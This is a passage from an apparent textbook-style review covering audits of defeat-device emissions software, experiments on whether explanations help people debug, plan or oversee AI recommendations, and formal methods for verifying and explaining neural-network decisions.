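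Even a sensible contract compares a car's behaviour only with that same car's behaviour. By the figures for the two Audis, the newer one would violate its contract at 60 mg/km, while the older one would satisfy its contract at 170 mg/km. Robust cleanness measures how consistently a car behaves, so regulators still need a fixed emissions limit.

Contracts can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a car emits 50 mg/km on one official cycle and 300 mg/km on another, and the output threshold is 100 mg/km. A drive close enough to both cycles would have to produce a result within 100 mg/km of both figures, which is impossible. Every car with these figures would fail, whether or not its software was doped.

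A car that passes every test may still be doped. Testers can try only finitely many drives, and each drive shows only one of the outputs the car might have produced. The contract doesn't restrict the manufacturer beyond the input threshold. Within that threshold, software can let emissions rise gradually to just below the output threshold. This gradual change could also get around the law, which according to Biewer and colleagues prohibits mechanisms that simply turn emissions cleaning off.

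### Published tests and gaming

The EU has since replaced the NEDC with a more realistic cycle and added the tests on public roads. The new cycle is also a single published profile, so software could recognise it in the same way. An auditor who uses a contract can publish the thresholds and keep the drives secret. A manufacturer could respond by cleaning the exhaust on every drive within 15 km/h of the official one and on no others. This would still be cheating, but it would be harder to program and would gain the manufacturer less.

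The road tests go further because they prescribe driving conditions instead of a fixed profile. To avoid detection, a doped car would have to keep its emissions low for as long as a drive could still count as a valid test, which includes a lot of ordinary driving. Publishing a test therefore does little harm if it covers most of the situations that matter.

Applicants might use the admissions monitor to game the system, because they could see from the invented counterparts which small change to an application brings a higher score. Biewer and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the results. But Alexa's counterpart is also the best evidence she could have in an appeal. A university could disclose it to her after the decision, though next year's applicants might learn from it.

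### What access to the code would add

With access to the source code, an auditor can look for hidden behaviour directly. D'Argenio and colleagues give a toy example of an exhaust controller that injects a cleaning fluid according to the throttle position x, which goes up to 2. The emissions are x³ / (2 × dose). The clean program always injects a dose of x², so the emissions are x/2. The doped program injects x² only at the throttle positions that occur in the official test, which go up to 1. Above 1 it injects x, so the emissions are x²/2. At full throttle, the doped program emits 2 units and the clean program emits 1.

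Their contract covers all positions and allows outputs to differ by 1. Anyone who can read the doped program sees the branch at once. An auditor without the code finds a violation only if she tries positions above 1.41, because below that the doped program's emissions stay within 1 of every standard result. With the code, she can also prove that the clean program keeps the contract at every position, which no number of tests could prove. The code may also reveal intent, because a branch that checks only for the official test is hard to explain innocently.

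Such a proof has to compare several runs of the same program. One way is to put two copies of the program side by side and prove a statement about the pair. Another is to write the contract in HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic that can refer to several traces at once, and run a model checker on a formal model. D'Argenio and colleagues demonstrated both on small examples. Real engine software is much larger, and the full definition is hard to check because it requires a suitable third run for every pair of runs.

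The auditor also has to make sure that she is examining the product as sold. A manufacturer under suspicion could supply a formal model that leaves out the hidden behaviour, or clean code that differs from what runs in its cars. Biewer and colleagues consider manufacturers' emission models untrustworthy for this reason. Measuring emissions at the exhaust pipe avoids the problem because it tests the cars people actually drive.

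Manufacturers can refuse access because intellectual property rights protect most commercial software. According to Biewer and colleagues, these rights also prohibit a product's owners from taking its software apart to see how it works. Manufacturers can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If they published the code of an engine controller, competitors could copy it and owners could more easily override built-in limits, as some already do with the speed limits of scooters and electric bikes. These concerns apply much less to letting an auditor inspect the code under a duty of confidentiality.

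External tests can also reduce how much a manufacturer has to reveal. Auditors can run them without permission. If a test drive breaks a generous contract, the regulator can demand the code that controls the exhaust on that drive instead of the whole program, provided that the auditor can verify that nothing else affects the result.

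## Experiments on whether explanations help people

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test people. In a controlled experiment, they randomly assign people to do a task with or without the explanation. They can then compare how well each group did (performance) or how well people think they understood (self-report), and the two measures can give different results.

### Programmers and users who ask why

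Some of the clearest evidence comes from debugging. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) tested the Whyline, a tool that records one run of a program and answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about it. The programmer moves a slider to the moment something went wrong, clicks on the faulty output and picks a question from a menu.

In one example, a painting program draws a line in the wrong colour. The programmer asks why the line has that colour, and the tool works backwards through the recording to the instruction that created it, which shows that the program used the green slider for the blue part of the colour. In an earlier study without the tool, people took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug, mostly by searching the code for the word "color".

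Twenty master's students in software engineering took part in the experiment. Half used the Whyline, and half used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which stops the program at chosen lines. For each of two bugs, the students had 30 minutes to find the cause and recommend a change. The bugs came from real reports about ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code.

| Task | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the conventional debugger |
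|---|---|---|
| remove a useless checkbox | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| repair a list that omits classes with the same name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the checkbox task, Whyline users were also about twice as fast. These are measures of performance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 10 to 3, but the result for the second task is less certain. Ko and Myers call it significant based on a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small numbers. By Fisher's exact test, which is better for small groups, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about 9% of the time if the tool made no difference.

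The Whyline helped people find the faulty method, but often did not help them understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the tool having no information about what the program is supposed to do. A model checker gets that information from the specification, so a cause computed from a counterexample might be more helpful for understanding the fault, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also provides little evidence about "why didn't" questions, because hardly anyone asked one.

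Nobody in the experiment knew ArgoUML's code beforehand, so the Whyline's advantage might be smaller for someone who has maintained a program for years. Neither group could edit the code, although programmers often test a guess by changing something. However, Ko and Myers had already found that an earlier Whyline, for the much simpler language Alice, cut debugging time by nearly a factor of eight.

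In a 2009 experiment, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied users who never see the code. They showed more than 200 people examples of the behaviour of a context-aware system, which acts on sensor data instead of explicit commands. They then tested how well participants understood the system and asked how much they trusted it. Explanations of why the system had done something improved understanding and increased trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to less understanding.

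### Explanations computed from formal models

Explanations of machines controlled by software are often harder to read than a Whyline answer. Jha reviewed 120 papers for *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) and concluded that the explanations rely on low-level visualisation that makes them unintelligible. A typical display lays a heatmap over a sensor's readings to mark the moments that influenced the output, and the user has to work out what this means. Jha adds that such explanations ignore circumstances like weather or vibration and give users nothing they can act on. Jha based these conclusions on reading papers and did not measure how many users fail to follow the displays.

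Counterexamples from a model checker have the same problem. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (2021) presents HyperVis, a tool that tries to make them readable for specifications that compare several runs of a system. A causal analysis finds a minimal set of values that produced the violation, and the tool highlights them and describes them in words. In one case study, this reduced a table with 680 columns to the one output that differed between the runs.

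Six people with good knowledge of model checking tried HyperVis in video calls lasting about an hour. They found a wrong transition in a small drone controller, corrected a faulty formula, and described a violation in a counterexample with 29 steps and 50 variables. All six succeeded at every task. These tasks measured performance, but nobody did them without HyperVis, and experts might have managed with the plain output. The results therefore show only that experts can use the tool. The participants' opinions were self-reported. One called the highlighting "extremely important", and most liked the verbal explanations, though one preferred the other views.

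*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) compared proofs shown as trees with proofs shown as text. The proofs were in description logic, a family of languages for defining terms and how they relate, for example in medicine. A program can derive surprising results from such definitions, such as that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand, and a proof lists the steps that lead there. The team expected different people to do better with different formats.

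In interviews, 16 students rated short proofs as easier than long ones. In a later online study, 173 people also ranked proofs shown as trees above proofs written as text, though the effects were very small (r of about 0.03 to 0.04). Both results are self-reported. When the online participants answered questions about the proofs, their scores did not differ significantly between formats.

The questions were too hard for this result to show that the format makes no difference. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and when almost everyone scores near the bottom, a better format can do little to raise scores. About 61% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind. The team simplified the tasks for a final study with 108 people, who still averaged only 2.30 out of 6, and again found no advantage for either format. Because every participant who answered questions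 about a proof saw some version of it, the studies can't show whether a proof helps more than a bare list of the definitions it depends on. Alrabbaa and colleagues name this as a question for future work.

The best evidence that explanations computed from a formal model help people comes from planning. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations for people whose wishes cannot all be satisfied. In advance, a program computes every minimal conflict, which is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. If a parent asks why she can't go shopping before sports, the program looks up the conflicts that contain this wish and answers that her child would then miss music school. The answer holds for every plan that keeps her other wishes, not only the one on the screen.

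The participants were crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. They chose which wishes to enforce, received a plan, and could revise their choice for up to 30 minutes. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and a better plan earned a bonus of up to £2.50 on top of the basic £5. In each of three tasks, 50 people could ask questions about the plan and 50 could not.

| Task | Minimal conflicts | Effect on points (performance) | Helpfulness (self-report) |
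|---|---|---|---|
| a parent's errands | 25 | significant gain throughout | 6 of 7 |
| parcels and fuel | 37 | significant gain from minute 15 | 6 of 7 |
| a Mars rover | 102 | no significant gain | 6 of 7 |

On average, the explanation group did better in all three tasks. In the rover task, however, the other group caught up, and the difference at 30 minutes could easily have been due to chance. Experience with the tool seems to matter in this task, since the advantage of explanations was larger, though still not significant, among people who had already used the tool in another task.

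Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, about a quarter of first-time users. This weakens the comparison because they could not apply the same filter to the other group, so the explanation group may have contained more people who made an effort. That probably doesn't fully explain the gains. The two groups did equally well on the parcel task, which came first, when everyone was new and the filter removed the most people. The explanation group did better only on later tasks. Comparing everyone who finished the task, including those who asked nothing, would have given a more reliable estimate.

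The researchers also asked people in the group without explanations what they would have liked to know. A common answer (16%) was the kind of conflict that the explanations describe. Another 14% asked about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a parcel for another to collect. A list of conflicts is of little use to someone who does not know the rules, which fits Halpern and Pearl's view that an explanation depends on what the person already knows.

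### Overseers who must notice faulty outputs

In the planning tasks the system was always right, whereas an overseer has to notice when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, the problem of telling signals from noise. Two rates matter: the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags (hits, H) and the share of correct outputs that she flags by mistake (false alarms, F). Her sensitivity, or ability to tell them apart, is

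d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, an overseer without explanations might flag 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of correct ones, which gives d′ = 1.53. If she flags 80% and 30% once she has explanations, d′ is 1.37. She catches more faults, but only because she has become more suspicious of everything. An experiment therefore has to include both faulty and correct outputs.

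In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, including Markus Langer, asked 218 people to judge how suitable six job applicants were. The participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores. The researchers measured both behaviour, by how far each participant's rating was from the system's score, and trust, with a questionnaire.

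Participants partly corrected the wrong scores, but those who saw explanations corrected them less. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. A general increase in reliance on the system would produce this pattern, because relying on it more changes a person's rating only when the two disagree. For example, suppose a participant thinks an applicant deserves 80 points and the system gives 48. If she weights both equally, her rating is 64. If an explanation leads her to give the system 60% of the weight, her rating drops to about 61, further from the truth. If the system also gives 80, her rating is 80 whatever the weights.

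Hunsicker and colleagues expected explanations to make errors more noticeable by drawing attention to a mismatch between a score and the CV, but the explanations did not have this effect. People did trust the system less when a score violated their expectations, and the researchers argue that people recognise errors through such violations. That account is less secure than the main result, because the researchers gave violated expectations a central role only after registering their hypotheses.

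A field experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations. Some worked alone, some received AI recommendations, and some received AI recommendations with written reasons. The reasons increased reliance on the AI and may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. It is hard to tell which rejections were mistakes when innovations are this new, so the experiment is better evidence about reliance than about accuracy.

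ScienceBlog describes an experiment, led by Maria De-Arteaga, that used a task with correct answers. An AI system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Explanations did not make decisions more accurate or fairer, but they could create a false impression of accuracy and fairness.

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI system helped people to classify texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions when people had to recognise deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped when people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

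To find out why, the reanalysis compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only the participants' judgements and with the explanations as well. The two results were nearly the same for positive and negative texts, so the explanations added almost nothing to what people had already learned from reading. Designers can use this calculation before building anything, by testing people without explanations, finding out what they miss, and then choosing explanations that supply it.

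Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but warning people against over-reliance may not improve their decisions. TRR 318, a German research centre on explainability, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which AI advice on classifying images became worse over time. Encouraging participants to be distrustful did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, probably because a general warning makes people doubt good advice as well as bad.

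Another idea is to show people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. An earlier study reported favourable results, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

### Why people can feel they understand when they don't

In the rover task, people again rated the explanations 6 out of 7 but did not do significantly better than the group without them, which illustrates the gap between felt and actual understanding. Participants could judge whether the answers seemed relevant, but not how many points they would have scored without them. Estimating that requires a comparison with the other group.

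An explanation of a wrong score can be as clear and coherent as an explanation of a right one, so a reader who asks only whether the reasons make sense will feel that she understands and accept the score. To find the error, she has to compare the reasons with something independent, such as the applicant's CV. The Whyline makes this step easy because each answer leads to the code, where the programmer can look for the mistake.

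Some people don't read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but analysis of the data showed that this was wrong. If an unread explanation still makes a system look trustworthy, it can increase people's reliance on the system without improving their understanding of it.

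People may also learn something false from an explanation. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, found that incorrect explanations of correct AI advice impaired people's knowledge of how to do the task and their reasoning about it. Such errors are hard to notice because the advice itself is correct.

Irrelevant explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, one with 242 participants, in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some trained with explanations and some without. A control group received maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each picture, regardless of which parts the classifier had used. This group predicted the decisions less well than people who had received no explanation. Such a control tests whether any highlighting would help simply by making people look harder. Most of the other experiments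 in this section lack one, so part of the benefit they report could come from extra attention.

Self-report is still worth collecting because people may not use an explanation they dislike. The quarter of first-time users who never asked the planner a question did not benefit from its answers.

### How far the results carry over

A small sample is less of a problem when the effect is large. Twenty people were enough to detect the Whyline's advantage on the checkbox task. The HyperVis study had only six people and no comparison group, so it cannot establish any advantage for HyperVis. Hunsicker and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 162 participants to detect a small effect, and they had 218.

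Whether students are suitable participants depends on the task. The Whyline students had a median of 1.5 years of industry experience, so they were fairly similar to junior programmers. Most of the people who read the description-logic proofs online would never need such a proof at work, so their low scores are weak evidence of how much a specialist would learn from one. The crowd workers in the planning study pursued points that somebody else had assigned, while real planners have their own priorities and know the domain.

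Most of the systems were also small. Eifler and colleagues designed their tasks, which had 13 to 15 wishes, so that a layperson could handle them in less than an hour. The Whyline study is the exception because it used ArgoUML, which makes its result more convincing. HyperVis could not draw its diagram of the system's states for the largest example in the sessions, and several participants missed having it, so explanations that work on small models may be unavailable for large ones.

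The hiring experiment also differs from real oversight in that half of its scores were wrong and participants saw only six applicants. Someone who checks thousands of mostly correct outputs has less reason to expect an error, so over-reliance may be worse in practice. Newer experiments are closer to an overseer's work. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants check factual claims under a time limit and can either use the AI's verdict or do more research. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) has people report illegal online posts and compares how much different kinds of explanation protect them from the AI's errors.

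Over-reliance has the broadest support of these findings. Different teams have found it with job applicants and innovations, and Hunsicker and colleagues cite two further experiments from 2021. They also cite studies in which explanations helped people recognise wrong outputs, so over-reliance is common but not inevitable. Ko and Myers repeated the Whyline's success in a second programming language, but they had invented the tool, so this was not an independent replication. Alrabbaa and colleagues found in two studies that a general reasoning test predicted how well people handled logical proofs, but they did not find this in their third study.

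There is less evidence on explications from formal models. The three studies of HyperVis, proof formats and planning conflicts all received money from the centre for perspicuous computing and were run by people who had helped develop the methods. None of them tested whether people given an actual cause or a responsibility share found the fault sooner than people without one.

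## Neural networks as components

Suppose a neural network replaces the biased arbiter's table. The network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn enough reward. Nobody writes a rule like "refuse user 2 after user 1's first request", and no single weight contains one.

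This hardly matters for the arbiter, which has two states and four combinations of requests, so an engineer can run the network on all eight cases and write the table herself. But a colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are too many such pictures to list. If a network steers a car, engineers can still model the car's surroundings, such as the course of the road and the effect of braking. But a model checker also needs a description of which action the network chooses in each state, and the engineers don't have one.

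An investigator can still apply the but-for test to a recorded run by changing one input and running the network again. Claims about all inputs, such as that certain facts guarantee a decision or that the car never hits a wall, are harder to prove. Researchers prove such claims about single decisions, analyse the network together with a model of its surroundings, or replace it with something readable.

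### Proving which inputs were enough

A classifier has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if 2a + b + c is at least 2. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 4, so the answer is yes. If a stays at 1, the sum is at least 2 whatever b and c are, so a alone is a sufficient reason for the yes. So are b and c together. Both reasons are minimal, meaning that no input can be dropped from either, but a alone is smaller.

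No single change turns the yes into a no, because the sum drops only to 2 without a and to 3 without b or without c. Changing both a and b, or both a and c, lowers the sum to 1 and turns the answer into a no.

To prove that a is sufficient, a solver looks for a counterexample, an input with a = 1 and the answer no. That would require 2 + b + c < 2, which is impossible. In a real network, most neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each has two cases. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula. But 50 neurons can have more than a quadrillion combinations of cases, and deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

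Verifiers avoid many of these cases by computing with ranges. If b is 1 and the other inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 1 and 4. These ranges tend to become too wide in later layers. If two neurons both output the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0. Simple range arithmetic gives −1 to 1 instead. A verifier that relies on ranges may therefore fail to confirm a true claim, though it never confirms a false one.

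To find a minimal sufficient reason, a program usually starts with all inputs and tries to drop them one by one, which takes at least one proof per input. The order affects which reason it finds. Dropping a first leaves b and c, whereas dropping c first leaves only a.

In tests on traffic signs, this procedure averaged six and a half hours per image. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to under three hours by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's output, so any reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a question, the program splits some of the merged neurons. Anchors, a popular method based on sampling, took 0.14 seconds per traffic sign, but only 17% of the reasons it presented as sufficient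 were in fact sufficient.

Dropping many inputs at once would save time, but inputs that are harmless to vary separately can change the answer when they vary together, as a and b can in the small classifier. To avoid this, the program in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much each pixel could help a rival answer. It lets a group of pixels vary only if their combined bounds are too small to change the result, then computes tighter bounds and repeats the process.

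Boumazouza and colleagues applied the program to a network with five convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, and two further layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. The first round freed about 5 of 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average. This took about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex network.

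Each explanation still contains more than half the picture. The guarantee is also narrower than for the small classifier, because the freed pixels may change by only 2 steps on a colour scale of 255. The explication is correct, but a reader would learn little from it about why the network classified the picture as a ship.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, let inputs vary over their whole range. To make this feasible, their program can assume that neurons stay in the same case as for the input being explained, and it adds this assumption to the explanation as a condition. They tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons each. An earlier method that did not fix or guide the cases never finished on networks with more than four layers, though the new method also ran out of time on some deeper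 networks.

These explanations can relate inputs to one another. For the small classifier, one such explanation would be "2a + b + c is at least 2", which covers every input classified as yes. For real networks the formulas can take up megabytes, so people need another program to turn them into something visual, such as a picture of how far each pixel could darken.

### Scores without a guarantee

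Many tools instead give each input a score. SHAP, one of the best known, is based on Shapley values. For the small classifier, one can define g(C) as the probability of a yes if the inputs in C stay at 1 and each of the others is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This probability is 5/8 when nothing is fixed, 3/4 when only b or only c is fixed, and 1 when only a is fixed. Shapley's formula then gives a score of 5/24 to a and 2/24 each to b and c.

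If the classifier instead requires a sum of at least 3, input a alone is no longer sufficient, because the sum is only 2 when b and c are 0. Yet the score of a rises to 11/24, while the scores of b and c stay at 2/24. Anyone who took a higher score to mean that a was sufficient would wrongly conclude that a is sufficient in this classifier but not in the first.

The scores instead measure how much each input raises the chance of a yes on average. They can be useful, and tools can estimate them by running the network on samples, even when the network is too large for a solver. But the average depends on which inputs one assumes to be likely, and it guarantees nothing about any particular case. Kolárik and colleagues note that SHAP and similar methods often give logically inconsistent explanations.

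### Runs with many decisions

A neural network that controls a reactive system produces an action at each step. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines a sufficient reason for a sequence of actions as a set of inputs, each at a particular step, that forces the network to repeat the whole sequence. The direct way to find one is to join a copy of the network for each step into one large network and give that to a solver, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

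If it is known how the surroundings behave, the search can use one copy of the network at a time. It starts with every input fixed at every step, then frees inputs at step 1 as long as the first action cannot change. The later actions cannot change either, because their inputs are still fixed. The search then does the same at step 2, but considers only states that can follow from step 1. If an input never changes during a run, fixing it at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, so the explanation needs to mention it only once.

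The team tested several methods on networks that move an agent across a grid with obstacles. Each network had eight inputs, and the runs had up to 14 steps:

| Method | What it guarantees | Average time | Average number of inputs in the reason | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each step separately | sufficient | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| all steps joined | minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| one step after another | minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
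| all steps joined | smallest | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| backwards from changes that alter an action | smallest | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The averages leave out unsolved runs, so the 405 seconds come from fewer than a third of the cases, probably the easier ones. The last method collects contrastive explanations and picks the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from each. In one run of eight steps, 5 of the 64 input values were enough to force the entire path. An explanation that small is readable, but the network had only eight inputs at each step, far fewer than a camera image would give it.

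### The network in its surroundings

Neither a proof of why a network chose an action nor the network's high accuracy establishes that the action was safe. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake. A network that matches an expert's choice in every state except one is almost perfectly accurate, but it may play badly if its one mistake leads into a hole.

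Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues developed deep statistical model checking to test networks in their surroundings. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), engineers model the surroundings as a Markov decision process and let the network pick the action in each state. Only chance then affects how a run unfolds, so a program can simulate many runs and count how many meet the specification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes the test case, in which a car must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall.

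To estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs, regardless of the size of the network. The method can therefore handle any network that runs fast enough. It is less suitable for rare accidents, since concluding with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without an accident. It also requires an executable formal model of the surroundings.

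A crash does not prove that the network made a mistake, because the car may have started too fast to stop in time. Hasan Ferit Eniser and colleagues, including Hoffmann and Maria Christakis, addressed this problem in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) by comparing a situation with an easier one. If the car reaches the goal but fails to reach it from the same start after the testers remove an obstacle, the network has a bug, because the earlier route would still have worked. Christakis, Hoffmann and Isabel Valera now lead a CPEC project on networks that choose actions.

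Testing cannot cover every state, but *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) proves an upper limit on the risk, within a model, of using a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The method divides the possible states into cells, and a verifier finds the actions the network could choose at any point in each cell. A model checker then calculates the risk as if all of those actions were possible throughout the cell, so the model's actual risk cannot be higher than the calculated one but may be much lower. Smaller cells give a better estimate, but dividing each variable into 100 intervals produces 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six.

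Marcel Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues instead group states by whether statements like "the speed is at most 3" are true of them. For networks that choose actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes bounds on the probability of each action in each group of states. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), earlier methods for such networks scale poorly to many layers and neurons.

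*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the most mature tools check only one decision at a time. For example, they can prove that a robot never drives forward when its sensors report an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly off. A network that passes such checks at every step can still cause an accident, because small errors add up over a long run. There are no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs, and most methods assume that engineers know how the surroundings behave. Verification is largely unsolved for networks with a memory of earlier inputs and for transformers, the type of network on which language models are based.

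The survey also covers tools that map all the states in which a network chooses a forbidden action, which would help an engineer repair the network. On one aircraft task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate tool covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

The networks in the yearly verification competition give an idea of the sizes researchers now attempt to verify. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks vary only a single pixel. In a benchmark of transformers that classify images, the networks had at most 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed it deliberately kept them small. A benchmark on whether a controller keeps a system stable over time used a network with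 275 parameters. Inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved all the tasks for a network.

### Replacing the network with something readable

Engineers can also train a readable controller to imitate the network. Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced the best-known method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It produces a decision tree, and *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the procedure:

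1. Let the current tree control the system, and record the states it reaches. (The network itself does this in the first round.)
2. Look up the network's action for each of these states, and add the results to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the examples, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

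The first step matters because a tree that makes a mistake may reach states the network would never reach, and it has to learn how to recover from them. In the third step, the weight of a state is the value of following the network minus the value of the worst action. If these values are 10 and −90 near a wall but 10 and 9 on an open road, the state near the wall gets a hundred times the weight.

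Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong. The proof covers only the tree, which imitates the network, so it does not apply if the engineer keeps the network as the controller. As an explanation of the network, the tree may be wrong in unusual states, as a simplified dtControl tree may be.

VIPER needs only the network's outputs, so it is limited by the size of the tree it produces, not the size of the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person cannot work through the tests that lead to an action in a deep tree, although a computer can always trace them.

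*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the network but adds a simple program as a backup. If the network's next action would take the system outside the region that the engineers have proved safe, the program takes over with an action that keeps it inside. The program can be much simpler than the network because it only has to be safe, not perform equally well. But it explains only the emergency actions, and the network's own actions, which control the system most of the time, remain unexplained.

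A proof can also be based on an understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. They worked out how the networks do this and used that knowledge to prove minimum levels of accuracy without trying every input. Better understanding of the mechanism gave better bounds, but small unexplained irregularities added up and weakened them.

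In related work, Kolárik and colleagues treated each layer as a step of a formal model and searched for an inductive invariant. Their prototype solved some small medical problems but timed out on every image benchmark.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that engineers should not need to explain a network afterwards. An explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it completely. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person denied bail cannot tell whether the explanation of her case is one of the wrong ones.

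Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts. Her example came from Florida, where courts used a secret commercial score called COMPAS. A rule with three conditions on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. She accepted that finding such rules can take more work and expertise, but thought it worthwhile when the stakes are high.

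Formal explanations partly answer her first argument. The claim that a = 1 guarantees a yes is true in every case, although it does not replace the classifier. But such claims take a lot of computation to prove for networks and, as the half-covered pictures show, are often hard to use. With a tree or a short rule, the reader can see the whole decision process at once.

Another reply is that people can read a model and still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people a simple model that predicted flat prices. Those who could see how it worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes. But Rudin's case does not depend entirely on the individual user, since auditors and critics can also find faults in a readable rule before anyone relies on it.

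Rudin's advice is hardest to apply to pictures, because nobody has found a short rule on pixels that recognises pedestrians reliably. She and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, so users can see which examples mattered. But trained layers still determine what counts as similar. For credit or bail decisions based on tabular data, her advice seems right unless tests show that a network is clearly better. A car needs a network to interpret its camera images, but the rule that decides when to brake could still be readable.

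### Specifying what the camera should see

A specification for a self-driving car might be □(pedestrian ahead → ◇stopped), with a time limit added. This formula is less precise than it looks, because nobody can define "pedestrian ahead" in terms of pixels. The car needs a trained network to recognise pedestrians because there is no such definition.

Formal explanations of single decisions avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian by explaining only the network's output. They can prove that certain pixels guarantee the output "pedestrian", but not that there is a pedestrian. Limits on how far pixel values may change, such as 2 steps in 255, don't define a pedestrian either, since a person who turns around changes the picture by much more.

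Researchers who analyse a network together with its surroundings often assume that it receives the true position and speed. To include a camera, they can use another network that generates pictures. Kaulen and colleagues describe such a benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The benchmark joins the picture generator and the controller into one network with four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Four inputs are much easier to analyse than thousands of pixels, but any proof holds only for pictures the generator can produce, so it does not cover snow if the generator never produces pictures of snow.

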